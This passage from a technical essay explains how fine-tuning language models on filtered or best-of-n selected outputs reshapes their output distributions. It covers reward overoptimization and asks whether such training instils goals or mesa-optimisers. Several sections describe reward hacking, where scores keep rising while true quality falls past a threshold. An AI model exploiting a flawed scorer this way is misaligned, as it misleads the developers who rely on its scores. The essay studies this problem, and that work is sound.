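Each round increases the right-hand side in two steps. The first step keeps the network fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the right-hand side. This q is the conditioned distribution above, which sampling and filtering approximate. Its KL divergence from π is −log p, so the two sides are equal. The second step keeps q fixed and fine-tunes the network to reduce KL(q, π), which raises the right-hand side. Since log p started equal to the right-hand side and can't be below it, log p must rise at least as much.

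The derivation also explains why self-generated data suit a network well. The conditioned distribution is closer to what the network already does than any other distribution that contains only accepted answers. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Google's PaLM 2-L on about 5,000 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The copy trained on one of the model's own solutions to each question did better than the copy trained on one human-written solution to each.

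The guarantee that log p cannot fall holds for exact steps on the training questions, but not for new questions. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions for each MATH problem and 64 for each programming problem. They kept at most 10 per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate, and fine-tuned the original model each round, as STaR does. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, about 6 points above its starting accuracy. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than the extra data alone. Presumably the improved model solved some questions that the original had failed to solve. On programming problems, the second round lowered test performance even though performance on the training problems kept rising. There were only 2,342 training problems, and the researchers suspect overfitting.

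### How far this is reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights to raise its expected reward. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is simply p. This makes the comparison with filtered fine-tuning easy to state. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. Then

∇log p = the average of ∇log π(y) over accepted answers.

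The right-hand side is the direction in which fine-tuning on accepted samples moves the weights. Davis and Recht's *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive this identity. For a single question, any change that raises log p also raises p, so the first small steps of filtered imitation and reinforcement learning point in the same direction.

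With many questions, the two objectives weight questions differently, because ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p. The logarithm gives a weight of 100 to a question that the network solves 1% of the time and a weight of 2 to one that it solves half the time. Drawing a limited number of answers reduces this difference. If a developer draws 32 answers per question and averages over the correct ones, the weight is (1 − (1 − p)³²)/p. For the 1% question that is 27.5, because about 72% of the time none of the 32 answers is right and the question is skipped. If the developer instead pools all accepted samples, easy questions supply more of them, and the first step follows the ordinary expected reward. Davis and Recht see no clear reason to prefer the logarithm. Under either objective, a network flexible enough to fit everything would eventually put all its probability on correct answers.

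After the first step, the samples come from an outdated version of the network. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that continued fine-tuning still maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Write π₀ for the network that produced the samples, p₀ for its acceptance rate and J for the expected reward of the new network π. With its constants included, the bound is

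J ≥ p₀ · (1 + the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over accepted samples).

It follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which holds for any positive u, with u = π(y)/π₀(y). Fine-tuning raises the average of log π(y), and everything else on the right side is fixed.

In the A/B/C example, p₀ is 0.4. Before training, the ratio is 1 for every answer, so the bound gives 0.4, which is the exact expected reward. After a perfect fit, B and C are both 2.5 times as probable as before, and the bound gives 0.4 × (1 + 0.916) = 0.77, but the true expected reward is 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the bound gets looser as the network moves away from the one that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving the samples unequal weights.

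The equivalence is weakest for rejected answers, which add nothing to the training data. A becomes less likely only because B and C become more likely and the probabilities must sum to 1. Most policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms for language models, subtract the average reward from each answer's reward. A rejected answer then gets a negative weight, and training lowers its probability directly. With fresh samples, this subtraction affects individual steps but doesn't change the average direction of a step. It matters more once the samples are old.

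*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training only on successes keeps the network closer to the distribution that produced the samples, which limits how far it can improve before it needs new ones. But leaving out the failures also protects the model, because negative examples can ruin it if training keeps lowering their probabilities. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that uses the wrong solutions to help train a separate verifier. V-STaR improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common code and mathematics benchmarks.

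With either approach, the network can't learn from a question it never gets right. Davis and Recht argue that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will help. STaR partly gets around this by using hints to sample reasoning from a different distribution, that of a model that already knows the answer.

Methods with similar objectives can produce different results. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, particularly reasoning. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy et al. (2026) propose an explanation for a related finding, that learning a scorer from preference data and then training against it beats fitting the data directly. They argue that when checking an answer is simpler than producing one, a simple scorer is easy to learn, and training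 then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple scorer.

If reinforcement learning gives networks goals and imitation doesn't, the direction of their shared first step can't be the reason. The difference would have to come from something else, such as the penalties on failed answers or the constant supply of fresh samples.

### When the scorer is the model's own confidence

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies selection without an outside judgement such as an answer key or a test suite. Its simplest scorer is the log-probability that the model itself assigns to a complete answer. The developer runs best-of-n with this scorer and fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. Huang and colleagues call this *sharpening*.

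In the A/B/C example, the top-ranked answer is now A, and best-of-4 raises its probability from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.974. This scorer makes the most common answer even more common, whereas the outside scorer in the earlier example ranked C, the rarest answer, highest.

Sharpening is useful because a model can't easily output its most probable answer when the text is long. Suppose a model starts its answer with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). After X it is evenly split between two endings, and after Y it chooses one ending 90% of the time. A decoder that takes the most probable token at each step starts with X and produces an answer with probability 0.30, but the most probable answer starts with Y and has probability 0.36. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no fast general method is known, while calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.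 Sharpening exploits this difference in difficulty, and is another case of amortised optimisation.

Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks. Picking the most probable of 50 answers was often more accurate than taking the most probable token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also improved accuracy. Both results depend on correct answers tending to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, as they noticeably did for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH. Where a model is confidently wrong, the same training should make the error more frequent.

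In this case, there is no outside preference to move into the weights. The developers chose confidence as the criterion, but the network's probabilities already ranked the answers, and training only made the network more likely to give its top-ranked ones. Someone comparing outputs before and after training would still see a new lean towards those answers. So even when selection has clearly changed a network's outputs, the change need not reflect anyone's judgement of the answers.

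### Filtered imitation in current training

Developers still use filtered imitation, often as a first stage before reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, describes fine-tuning as a common "cold start" that gives an agent basic skills. The training examples are correct attempts, either from a stronger model or from the agent itself over repeated rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses both stages to train an agent that operates a computer. In each round, the developers add newly verified attempts to the training set and fine-tune the same base model again, as in STaR and ReST-EM. They then switch to reinforcement learning to get past a plateau, with rewards based on automatic checks of whether the task succeeded.

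STaR is still a baseline for newer methods. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as putting accuracy first, often with a large loss of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. This loss may occur because the model trains only on successful attempts, which contain few examples of justified doubt.

An engineering result suggests that imitating successes can be safer than policy gradients when success is rare. In *HexIt*, Narayanan and Persson (2026) trained a small network to cut solid shapes into six-sided blocks for physical simulations. Half of the test shapes it solved took more than 150 decisions, and only the finished result counted as a success or a failure. A program that chose moves at random never succeeded.

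The researchers first trained the network to imitate known solutions for 22,465 shapes. They then ran up to five rounds of expert iteration, in which the network attempted 12,000 other shapes and trained on its accepted solutions. They kept at most two solutions per shape, preferring those with the fewest blocks. On large shapes with bevelled edges or corners, the share solved within 20 attempts rose from 20.3% to 35.5%. A control run that kept training on the first round's solutions, without collecting new ones, barely improved. This suggests the gains came from the new solutions, although there was only one control run and it did not differ quite enough from the full method to be statistically significant.

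Narayanan and Persson also tested whether policy gradients could improve the same starting network. They ran three rounds on 64 shapes, with 1,024 attempts per round. PPO, GRPO and VinePPO are policy-gradient methods that differ mainly in how they estimate whether an action was better than average. POPO trains only on successful attempts. The table shows the versions of PPO, GRPO and VinePPO that stopped updating once the network had changed too much.

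| Method | Training shapes solved per attempt | Validation shapes solved within 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 31.3% | 94.4% |
| POPO, successes weighted by probability | 38.8% | 90.6% |
| POPO, successes weighted equally | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| PPO | 16.6% | 87.0% |
| GRPO | 18.1% | 86.3% |
| VinePPO | 10.0% | 79.8% |

All three policy-gradient methods made the network worse, even on the shapes used in training. The starting network succeeded in 339 of 1,024 attempts. Without the safeguard, that number fell to 24 with PPO and 5 with GRPO by the third round.

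The matched test did not include the full expert-iteration method, so the two results are not directly comparable. Narayanan and Persson also did not tune the policy-gradient settings for this test. The policy-gradient methods used a hand-designed reward for partial progress, which may have rewarded the wrong moves, because a shape often has to become less regular before the network can finish it. The network has only about 460,000 parameters, thousands of times fewer than most language models. The results in *Agent Q* point the other way for language models, so the better method probably depends on the task, and especially on how often the network already succeeds.

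## What does training on best-of-n winners do to a model's output distribution?

Best-of-n changes the relative odds of the answers because the scorer ranks them against one another, whereas a pass-or-fail filter leaves the relative odds of the accepted answers unchanged. Training on the winners once has a limited effect, but the effects of repeated rounds multiply.

### How rank changes an answer's probability

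As Beirami and colleagues proved, best-of-n returns answer y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n, where F(y) and F⁻(y) are the chances that one draw scores no higher than y and strictly lower than y. If no two answers tie, the gap between F(y) and F⁻(y) is π(y), the network's original probability for y. The formula therefore factorises into

π(y) · F(y)^(n−1) · S(y),

where S(y) = 1 + s + s² + … + s^(n−1) and s = F⁻(y)/F(y). Sessa and colleagues use this version in *BOND*. The factor F(y)^(n−1) penalises low-ranked answers. An answer in the middle of the ranking, with F = 0.5, loses half its weight with each extra draw. S(y) corrects for the chance that the same answer turns up more than once among the n draws, and lies between 1 and n.

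For the network that gives answers A, B and C, with C ranked highest, best-of-4 works out as follows.

| Answer | Original probability | F³ | S | Multiplier (F³ · S) | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.729 | 2.407 | 1.755 | 0.527 |
| C | 0.100 | 1.000 | 3.439 | 3.439 | 0.344 |

The multiplier grows with rank and cannot exceed n, so one round of best-of-4 can at most quadruple an answer's probability. Someone with both the original and distilled networks can recover the scorer's ordering by dividing the new probabilities by the old ones. The distilled network alone isn't enough, since its most common answer is B.

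### The reward that best-of-n maximises

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original network. The objective is to maximise

the average of r(y) − β · KL(new policy, original policy),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is π(y)·exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Sessa and colleagues point out that best-of-n has exactly this form if β = 1/(n−1) and

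r(y) = log F(y) + log S(y)/(n−1).

Substituting these gives exp(r(y)/β) = F(y)^(n−1) · S(y), which is the multiplier in the table. Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of a reinforcement-learning problem, and drawing more candidates amounts to weakening the penalty.

The main part of this reward, log F(y), is the logarithm of the answer's rank among the network's own answers. With long texts, the network almost never produces the same answer twice, so S(y) is close to n for nearly every answer and cancels in the rescaling. S(y) has a large effect when there are only three possible answers. Without it, C would have a probability of 0.223 instead of 0.344.

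Because of the logarithm, the model gains more reward by avoiding bad answers than by finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises log F by 2.3, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7.

The reward also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one scorer gives A, B and C the scores 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and 1.1. Best-of-4 produces the same distribution with either, so the distilled network learns the scorer's ordering but not the size of the gaps between scores. Training favors the best answer just as strongly when it is only trivially better as when the alternatives are dangerous. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ignoring the size of the scores makes the method more resistant to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scorer).

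With a small change to the selection rule, the scale of the scores affects the output distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a decoder that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is an adjustable temperature. As n grows, the output distribution approaches π(y)·exp(score/λ), rescaled, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With λ = 1 and many draws, C has probability 0.343 under the scorer that rates it 2 and 0.175 under the one that rates it 1.1.

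### Three ways to fit the winners

If the network could match the best-of-n distribution perfectly, it wouldn't matter how the training measured the mismatch. Real networks fit imperfectly, and then the choice of measure affects which errors they make. *BOND* compares three:

- The *forward* KL divergence averages log(target/network) over answers drawn from the target, here the best-of-n distribution. Minimising it is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. It heavily penalises a network that misses answers the target often gives.
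- The *backward* KL divergence averages log(network/target) over the network's own answers. Minimising it is reinforcement learning with the reward above. It heavily penalises a network that gives answers the target rarely gives.
- The *Jeffreys* divergence is a weighted average of the two.

Suppose the target gives two of ten possible answers a probability of 0.496 each and the other eight 0.001 each. A limited network can either spread its probability evenly over all ten, or put 0.99 on one of the two good answers and split the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine.

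| Network | Forward KL (nats) | Backward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over all ten answers | 1.55 | 3.36 |
| Concentrated on one good answer | 2.68 | 0.68 |

Forward training would select the spread-out network, which gives a bad answer 80% of the time, while backward training would select the concentrated one, which almost never gives the other good answer. So when the fit is imperfect, part of the trained network's preference comes from the loss function rather than the scorer.

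Sessa and colleagues tested the three losses on a T5 language model that wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, and used a second T5 model to score the summaries. They estimated each summary's rank by comparing it with 16 others from the original network. With n = 8, an equal mix of forward and backward KL reduced both divergences. The mix also raised the summaries' rank about as much as backward KL alone, and more than forward KL alone.

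Google trained its Gemma models with J-BOND, a version of the method that needs less computation. For each prompt, J-BOND draws one answer from the network in training and two from an *anchor*, a copy whose weights slowly follow the network's. The forward part trains the network on the better of the anchor's two answers. The backward part gives the network's own answer a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the anchor's answers, and 0 otherwise. This rule is crude, but it gives a median answer the right reward on average. Such an answer scores below both anchor answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, which equals its log-rank.

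On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than a standard policy-gradient method did at any of four penalty strengths. The comparison uses the reward model's scores, so it shows how well training moved that model's ranking of outputs into the weights, but not whether the ranking was good.

### Twenty rounds of best-of-2

If a network already reproduces the best-of-4 distribution, running best-of-4 on it gives the same distribution as running best-of-16 on the original network. This is because picking the best answer from each of four groups of four, and then the best of those four, gives the best of all sixteen. In the formula, raising F to the power n twice gives F to the power n². For the A/B/C network, a second round gives C a probability of 0.815, B 0.185 and A 0.0003.

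Sessa and colleagues use this property to avoid drawing many candidates. In the summary task, training towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 eventually stopped improving, stopping sooner for smaller n. Repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the reward, with about the same KL divergence.

Training a network to match its own best-of-2 distribution exactly, 20 times in a row, produces the same distribution as taking the best of N = 1,048,576 draws from the original network. Each training example takes two draws per round, or 40 across all rounds, instead of about a million. If the original network gave its top-ranked answer once in a million draws, the final network would give it about 65% of the time. By the usual formula, log N − (N−1)/N, the KL divergence of the final network from the original is about 12.9 nats.

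For a real network, each of the assumptions behind these figures can fail.

The KL formula is an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues show that it is guaranteed to be close to the true KL divergence if N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. For N = 1,048,576, that means every answer must be much rarer than one in a trillion. Long texts can easily meet this condition. For the A/B/C network, the formula gives far too high a value at this N, because the KL divergence can't exceed log 10 (2.3 nats), its value when the network always answers C.

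Each exact round doubles the probability of a very rare top-ranked answer, but in practice the doubling usually depends on collecting enough winners to include that answer. If the answer starts at a probability of one in a million and the first round collects 10,000 winners, there is only about a 2% chance that it appears among them. Usually the network would have no example to learn from, and the doubling would not begin unless training on similar answers happened to raise the answer's probability.

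**Exact fitting.** Any fitting error in one round carries into the next. Errors in estimating an answer's rank, F, also have a larger effect as n grows. Underestimating F by 1% lowers the answer's weight by about 3% in best-of-4 and by more than 99.99% in best-of-1,000.

If the scorer rates several answers equally and the decoder chooses among them at random, selection doesn't change their relative odds, no matter how many rounds it runs.

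The tournament argument also requires the same scorer in every round. If the scorer changes or its choices are partly random, the rounds no longer combine into a single best-of-N.

### When people do the selecting

Users can also do the scoring. Image generators such as Midjourney offer users four pictures for each request, and the ones they pick can end up in the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They assume that a user sees K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the user likes it. This is soft best-of-n with λ = 1. The next model trains only on the chosen candidates, and the loop repeats.

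With many candidates per choice, each round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t·r), and the resulting distribution solves the reinforcement-learning problem above with β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. The training process reaches this distribution without being given a reward function or the rejected candidates.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least

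((K − 1)/K) · Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. The average therefore keeps rising until all the remaining outputs have the same reward. If the original model gives the top-rated outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. Among equally liked outputs, the model's original odds survive.

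Even when a selection rule takes the size of the scores into account, their size affects only how quickly the top-ranked output comes to dominate. In the limit of many candidates, if A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, C's probability reaches 0.9999 after ten rounds. If they score 0, 1 and 1.1, C's probability is only 0.48 after ten rounds, but it reaches 0.98 after 50.

The researchers tested the loop on a generator of small images in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more uneven, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A side effect of the scorer can therefore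 skew a model's outputs towards classes that nobody chose to favour.

Mixing in real data limits the drift. Here λ is now the ratio of curated to real data. Ferbach and colleagues show that if λ < 1/(K − 1), the model stays within −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) nats of the real data. With four candidates and λ = 0.2, the limit is 0.92 nats. The guarantee covers only mixtures in which the curated share is below 1/K, or a quarter for four candidates. In the image experiment, a mixture that was one-third curated kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward still rose.

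Later papers change one assumption at a time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) assumes some curators are malicious, and reports that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from them.

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with two, for example one for each of two groups of users. Each selection uses one reward with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. Under the paper's assumptions, the model keeps producing both groups' favourites, in proportions close to q and 1 − q. How close depends on *leakage*, an upper bound on how much one group's reward boosts the other group's favourites relative to its own. With q = 0.7 and a leakage of 0.1 in each direction, the share of the larger group's favourites ends up between 67% and 78%.

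This result depends on exact fitting, many candidates per choice and two separate sets of favourites. It also assumes that selection never favours anything outside those sets. Otherwise, a compromise answer that both groups like almost as much as their own favourites could spread at the expense of both sets.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a training loop in which users gradually come to like what the model shows them. Without real data, any output can become a stable end point if the model already produces it often enough and users already lean towards it. The researchers call this "winner lock-in". With a large enough share of real data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Under lock-in, the final preference comes partly from what the model tended to produce early on, so the users' preference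 did not simply move into the weights.

### When the scorer is wrong

So far the standard of success has been the scorer's ranking. That ranking is usually only a proxy for what people want, and selecting harder on a proxy eventually produces worse answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used those models to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

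The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above). The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. A larger scorer or more training data for the scorer raised the peak. A larger language model didn't reach the peak any sooner.

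Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the scorer was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the scorer may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra length no longer helps. Random error in the scores is less harmful. In a simple model where the errors are normally distributed, the true score rises more slowly because of them but never falls.

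Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve like the one Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods that train the network directly on people's comparisons.

Because rounds of selection compound, it is easy to pass the peak. Sixteen exact rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-65,536, which is beyond the largest n that Gao and colleagues tested. As an example, let u be an answer's rank according to the scorer, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true quality is u − ½u^20. Quality then tracks rank closely for most answers (0.84 at the 90th percentile), but the scorer badly overrates the very top, where quality is only 0.5, no better than the median answer. The average of u^k over best-of-n winners is n/(n + k), which gives the following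 results.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent n | Average rank by the scorer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.621 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.889 | 0.746 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.985 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.999 | 0.509 |

Each round after the third makes the answers worse, but their scores keep improving, so a developer who watches only the scores would not notice the decline.

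Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the best stopping point the *hacking threshold*. They compare the later decline in true reward to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has likely overestimated the item's value the most. They state that, as n grows, the average true reward has at most one turning point for any true reward function.

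That statement holds when true quality rises and then falls only once along the scorer's ranking, as in the table, but not in general. For example, if the only good answers lie between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the ranking and between the 99.9th and 99.99th, the probability of returning a good answer is 0.27 at n = 6, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and rises to 0.70 at n = 2,500.

HedgeTune, the researchers' method for finding the threshold, needs a sample of answers with both the scorer's ratings and the true ones. In one test, they reversed the scorer's ordering for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's choices, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Some of these small models disagreed with the larger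 one so consistently that it was best not to select at all.

How far selection can safely go also depends on how much preference data the scorer learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having normally distributed true quality, with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in average quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

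where K is now the KL divergence from the original network, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), more selection adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. Applied to repeated training, this bound is demanding. Each extra round of best-of-2 adds up to log 2 nats, so the amount of preference data would have to double every round to keep pace.

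In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n ran up to n = 8,192. The peak gain grew with √log M, as predicted. But for the smallest scorers, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

Collecting new judgements between rounds should help. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k stages, each with a newly trained reward model, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log k. They assumed that each new reward model is as good as the last, and did not test the prediction.

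### Does the trained network now have a reward function?

Since best-of-n solves a reward-maximisation problem, it is tempting to say that a network trained on the winners now has that reward function. One can even calculate it. Rearranging the solution π(y)·exp(r(y)/β) gives

r(y) = β · log(new probability of y / original probability of y) + a constant.

With β = 1/3, the distilled A/B/C network has rewards of −0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.41 for C.

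But the same calculation works for any network that gives every possible answer some probability, however the network was produced. It works because any such distribution can be written as a chosen base distribution multiplied by an exponential factor (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). A loaded die, for example, is the optimal policy for a reward that favours the face it shows most often. If someone added random noise to a network's weights, the calculation would return a reward function for the resulting change in its outputs.

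The calculated rewards also depend on which β and base distribution the analyst chooses. Using β = 1 instead of 1/3 triples all the rewards, and changing the base distribution can change their order. If the base is a network that gives A, B and C equal probability, the distilled network's rewards (with β = 1) are −0.94, 0.46 and 0.03, so B now has the highest reward. The same calculation also gives a reward function for the original network, with A highest, even though no scorer had yet been used to select outputs.

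A recovered reward is therefore a compact description of how two sets of output probabilities differ, and it establishes only a revealed preference. It could still be useful if a reward fitted on some prompts predicted the network's outputs on others. That would show that the preference is more than a list of memorised answers, though a preference that generalises is still not a goal.

The reward also depends on the answer itself, not on its effects. In the earlier example, where C was the fastest program, the formula gives C the highest reward whether the network writes it out of habit or because it predicts that C will be fast.

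## Why might a network trained on selected outputs acquire a goal, and why might it not?

A reward calculated from a distilled network's probabilities is equally consistent with the network having a habit or a goal. To expect one rather than the other, we need a theory of which computations training tends to produce. Researchers have proposed several theories and disagree about them. Most were writing about plain text prediction or reinforcement learning, so we have to infer how their arguments apply to networks that imitate selected outputs.

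### Prediction without preferences

Filtered fine-tuning uses the same loss as ordinary language-model training, which adjusts the weights to make the next token of a text more probable. The pseudonymous writer porby argues that this kind of training doesn't produce goals. The argument appears in *FAQ* (2023), a series of questions and answers about what porby calls *goal agnosticism*.

A goal-agnostic system meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so a utility function that describes it well assigns value only to giving the right output for each input. Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

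A predictor trained on many players' games can still play chess to win, because it will produce strong moves if the prompt implies a strong player. But the preference for winning comes from the prompt, and a different prompt removes it.

Porby expects training to produce such systems because the data are varied. Suppose a predictor learns from games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions about ordinary chess, those predictions get worse, and training weakens the preference there. The preference survives only in antichess. As the data grow to include more games, conversations and computer programs, any preference that applied everywhere would make some predictions worse. Porby therefore puts the chance of one developing within the range of the training data at effectively zero.

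Whether a network acquires a goal also depends on the loss function. To steer its text towards something easy to predict, a predictor would have to give a convenient token more probability than the data justify, which raises the loss at that token. In ordinary training, the later tokens come from the data set whatever the network outputs, so steering doesn't lower the loss on them. With reinforcement learning that rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, steering could increase the reward.

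Porby doesn't extend the claim to every predictor: a network trained only to predict one person would not be goal-agnostic, because people have preferences about the world. Porby thinks that the fine-tuning behind ChatGPT departs only slightly from the ideal, though it may build the assistant's values into the network so that they no longer depend on a prompt. Heavy reinforcement learning with rare, delayed rewards is more worrying, because networks with many different goals could earn the reward.

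Porby accepts that a predictor playing a dangerous character can do as much harm as the character would. But someone has to get the predictor to play that character, Porby argues, whereas a system with a harmful goal of its own would pursue it by default. This argument gets weaker as training narrows a network to a single character.

### What selection adds to prediction

*FAQ* discusses a case close to distillation, in which a new predictor is trained on the outputs of another predictor that was prompted to play strong chess. Asked whether the new predictor is still goal-agnostic, porby answers "Maybe? Probably?" If the training data also include many other inputs with sensible outputs, the new predictor in effect has a built-in prompt. If the data don't constrain its behaviour outside chess, unconditional preferences have more room to develop. Even then, porby would not expect a chess maximiser,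 because the new predictor is imitating.

Selection weakens this reassurance. Suppose a model starts its answers with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. Answers that start with X pass a test 20% of the time, and those that start with Y pass 80% of the time. Half of all answers pass, and 80% of those start with Y, so a network that fits the accepted answers will start with Y 80% of the time. Every training step was ordinary prediction, yet the probability of an early token rose because of what tends to follow it. The filter supplied the information about consequences that text prediction normally lacks. Porby remarks that some forms of training could count as "predictive" and still leave much more room for goals than the usual kind, and repeated selection looks like one of them.

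A single scorer also undermines the argument from variety. If one reward model selected all the data, the answers about cookery, law and programming all lean towards what that model scores highly. A general preference for high scores would not make any of the predictions worse, so training would not penalise it. Training would not necessarily create it, though, because separate habits for each subject would fit the data just as well.

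### Stored solutions and fresh search

A distilled network is a case of amortised optimisation, because it maps problems to solutions that a search or selection found earlier. Direct optimisation, such as MCTS, works out a new answer for each problem. Some researchers use this distinction to argue that a distilled network does not pursue the scorer's criterion at all, but repeats and generalises from answers that met it in the past.

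A decoder that selects among candidates can use extra computing time to return C more often, but the distilled network can't. In the A/B/C example, the decoder returns C 34% of the time with 4 candidates, 81% with 16, and 99.9% with 64. A single draw from the distilled network gives C 34% of the time, however much computing time is available.

Distilled networks should also stray less from familiar behaviour than direct optimisers do. A long enough search can find a move unlike any it has made before. A distilled network's behaviour in a new situation depends on how it generalises from its examples, and more training brings it closer to the distribution of those examples, not beyond it. If so, distilled networks should be more predictable than direct optimisers, and the choice of data should matter as much as the choice of reward.

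In expert iteration, though, the examples change with every round. The loop that produces the networks does direct optimisation, even though each network does only amortised optimisation. We may therefore be able to infer little about the network after round 20 from the data used in round 1.

A more basic difficulty is that the best way to predict solutions may be to solve the problems, in which case training could build a direct optimiser inside the network. Proponents of the distinction are uncertain about this but think it unlikely, mainly because a single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and no loops, which leaves little room for a powerful search.

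But a language model doesn't have to answer in a single pass. It can write out one approach, detect that it fails, and try another, using the text as working memory. When the selected data contain such reasoning, the network learns to imitate the search as well as its results, and it can then use extra time. The distinction therefore fits a chess network that moves after one pass much better than it fits a language model trained on long reasoning.

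### When training might build a search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when training would produce a network that searches. It calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective is a *mesa-objective*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

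They give a simple model of why varied tasks would favour an internal search. Measure optimisation power in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits in whatever situation arises. The rest goes into ready-made habits, which it has to divide among all N situations. The total for each situation is

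(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best choice is then x = N/2, as long as f(x) doesn't exceed P.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from internal search | Bits from habits | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

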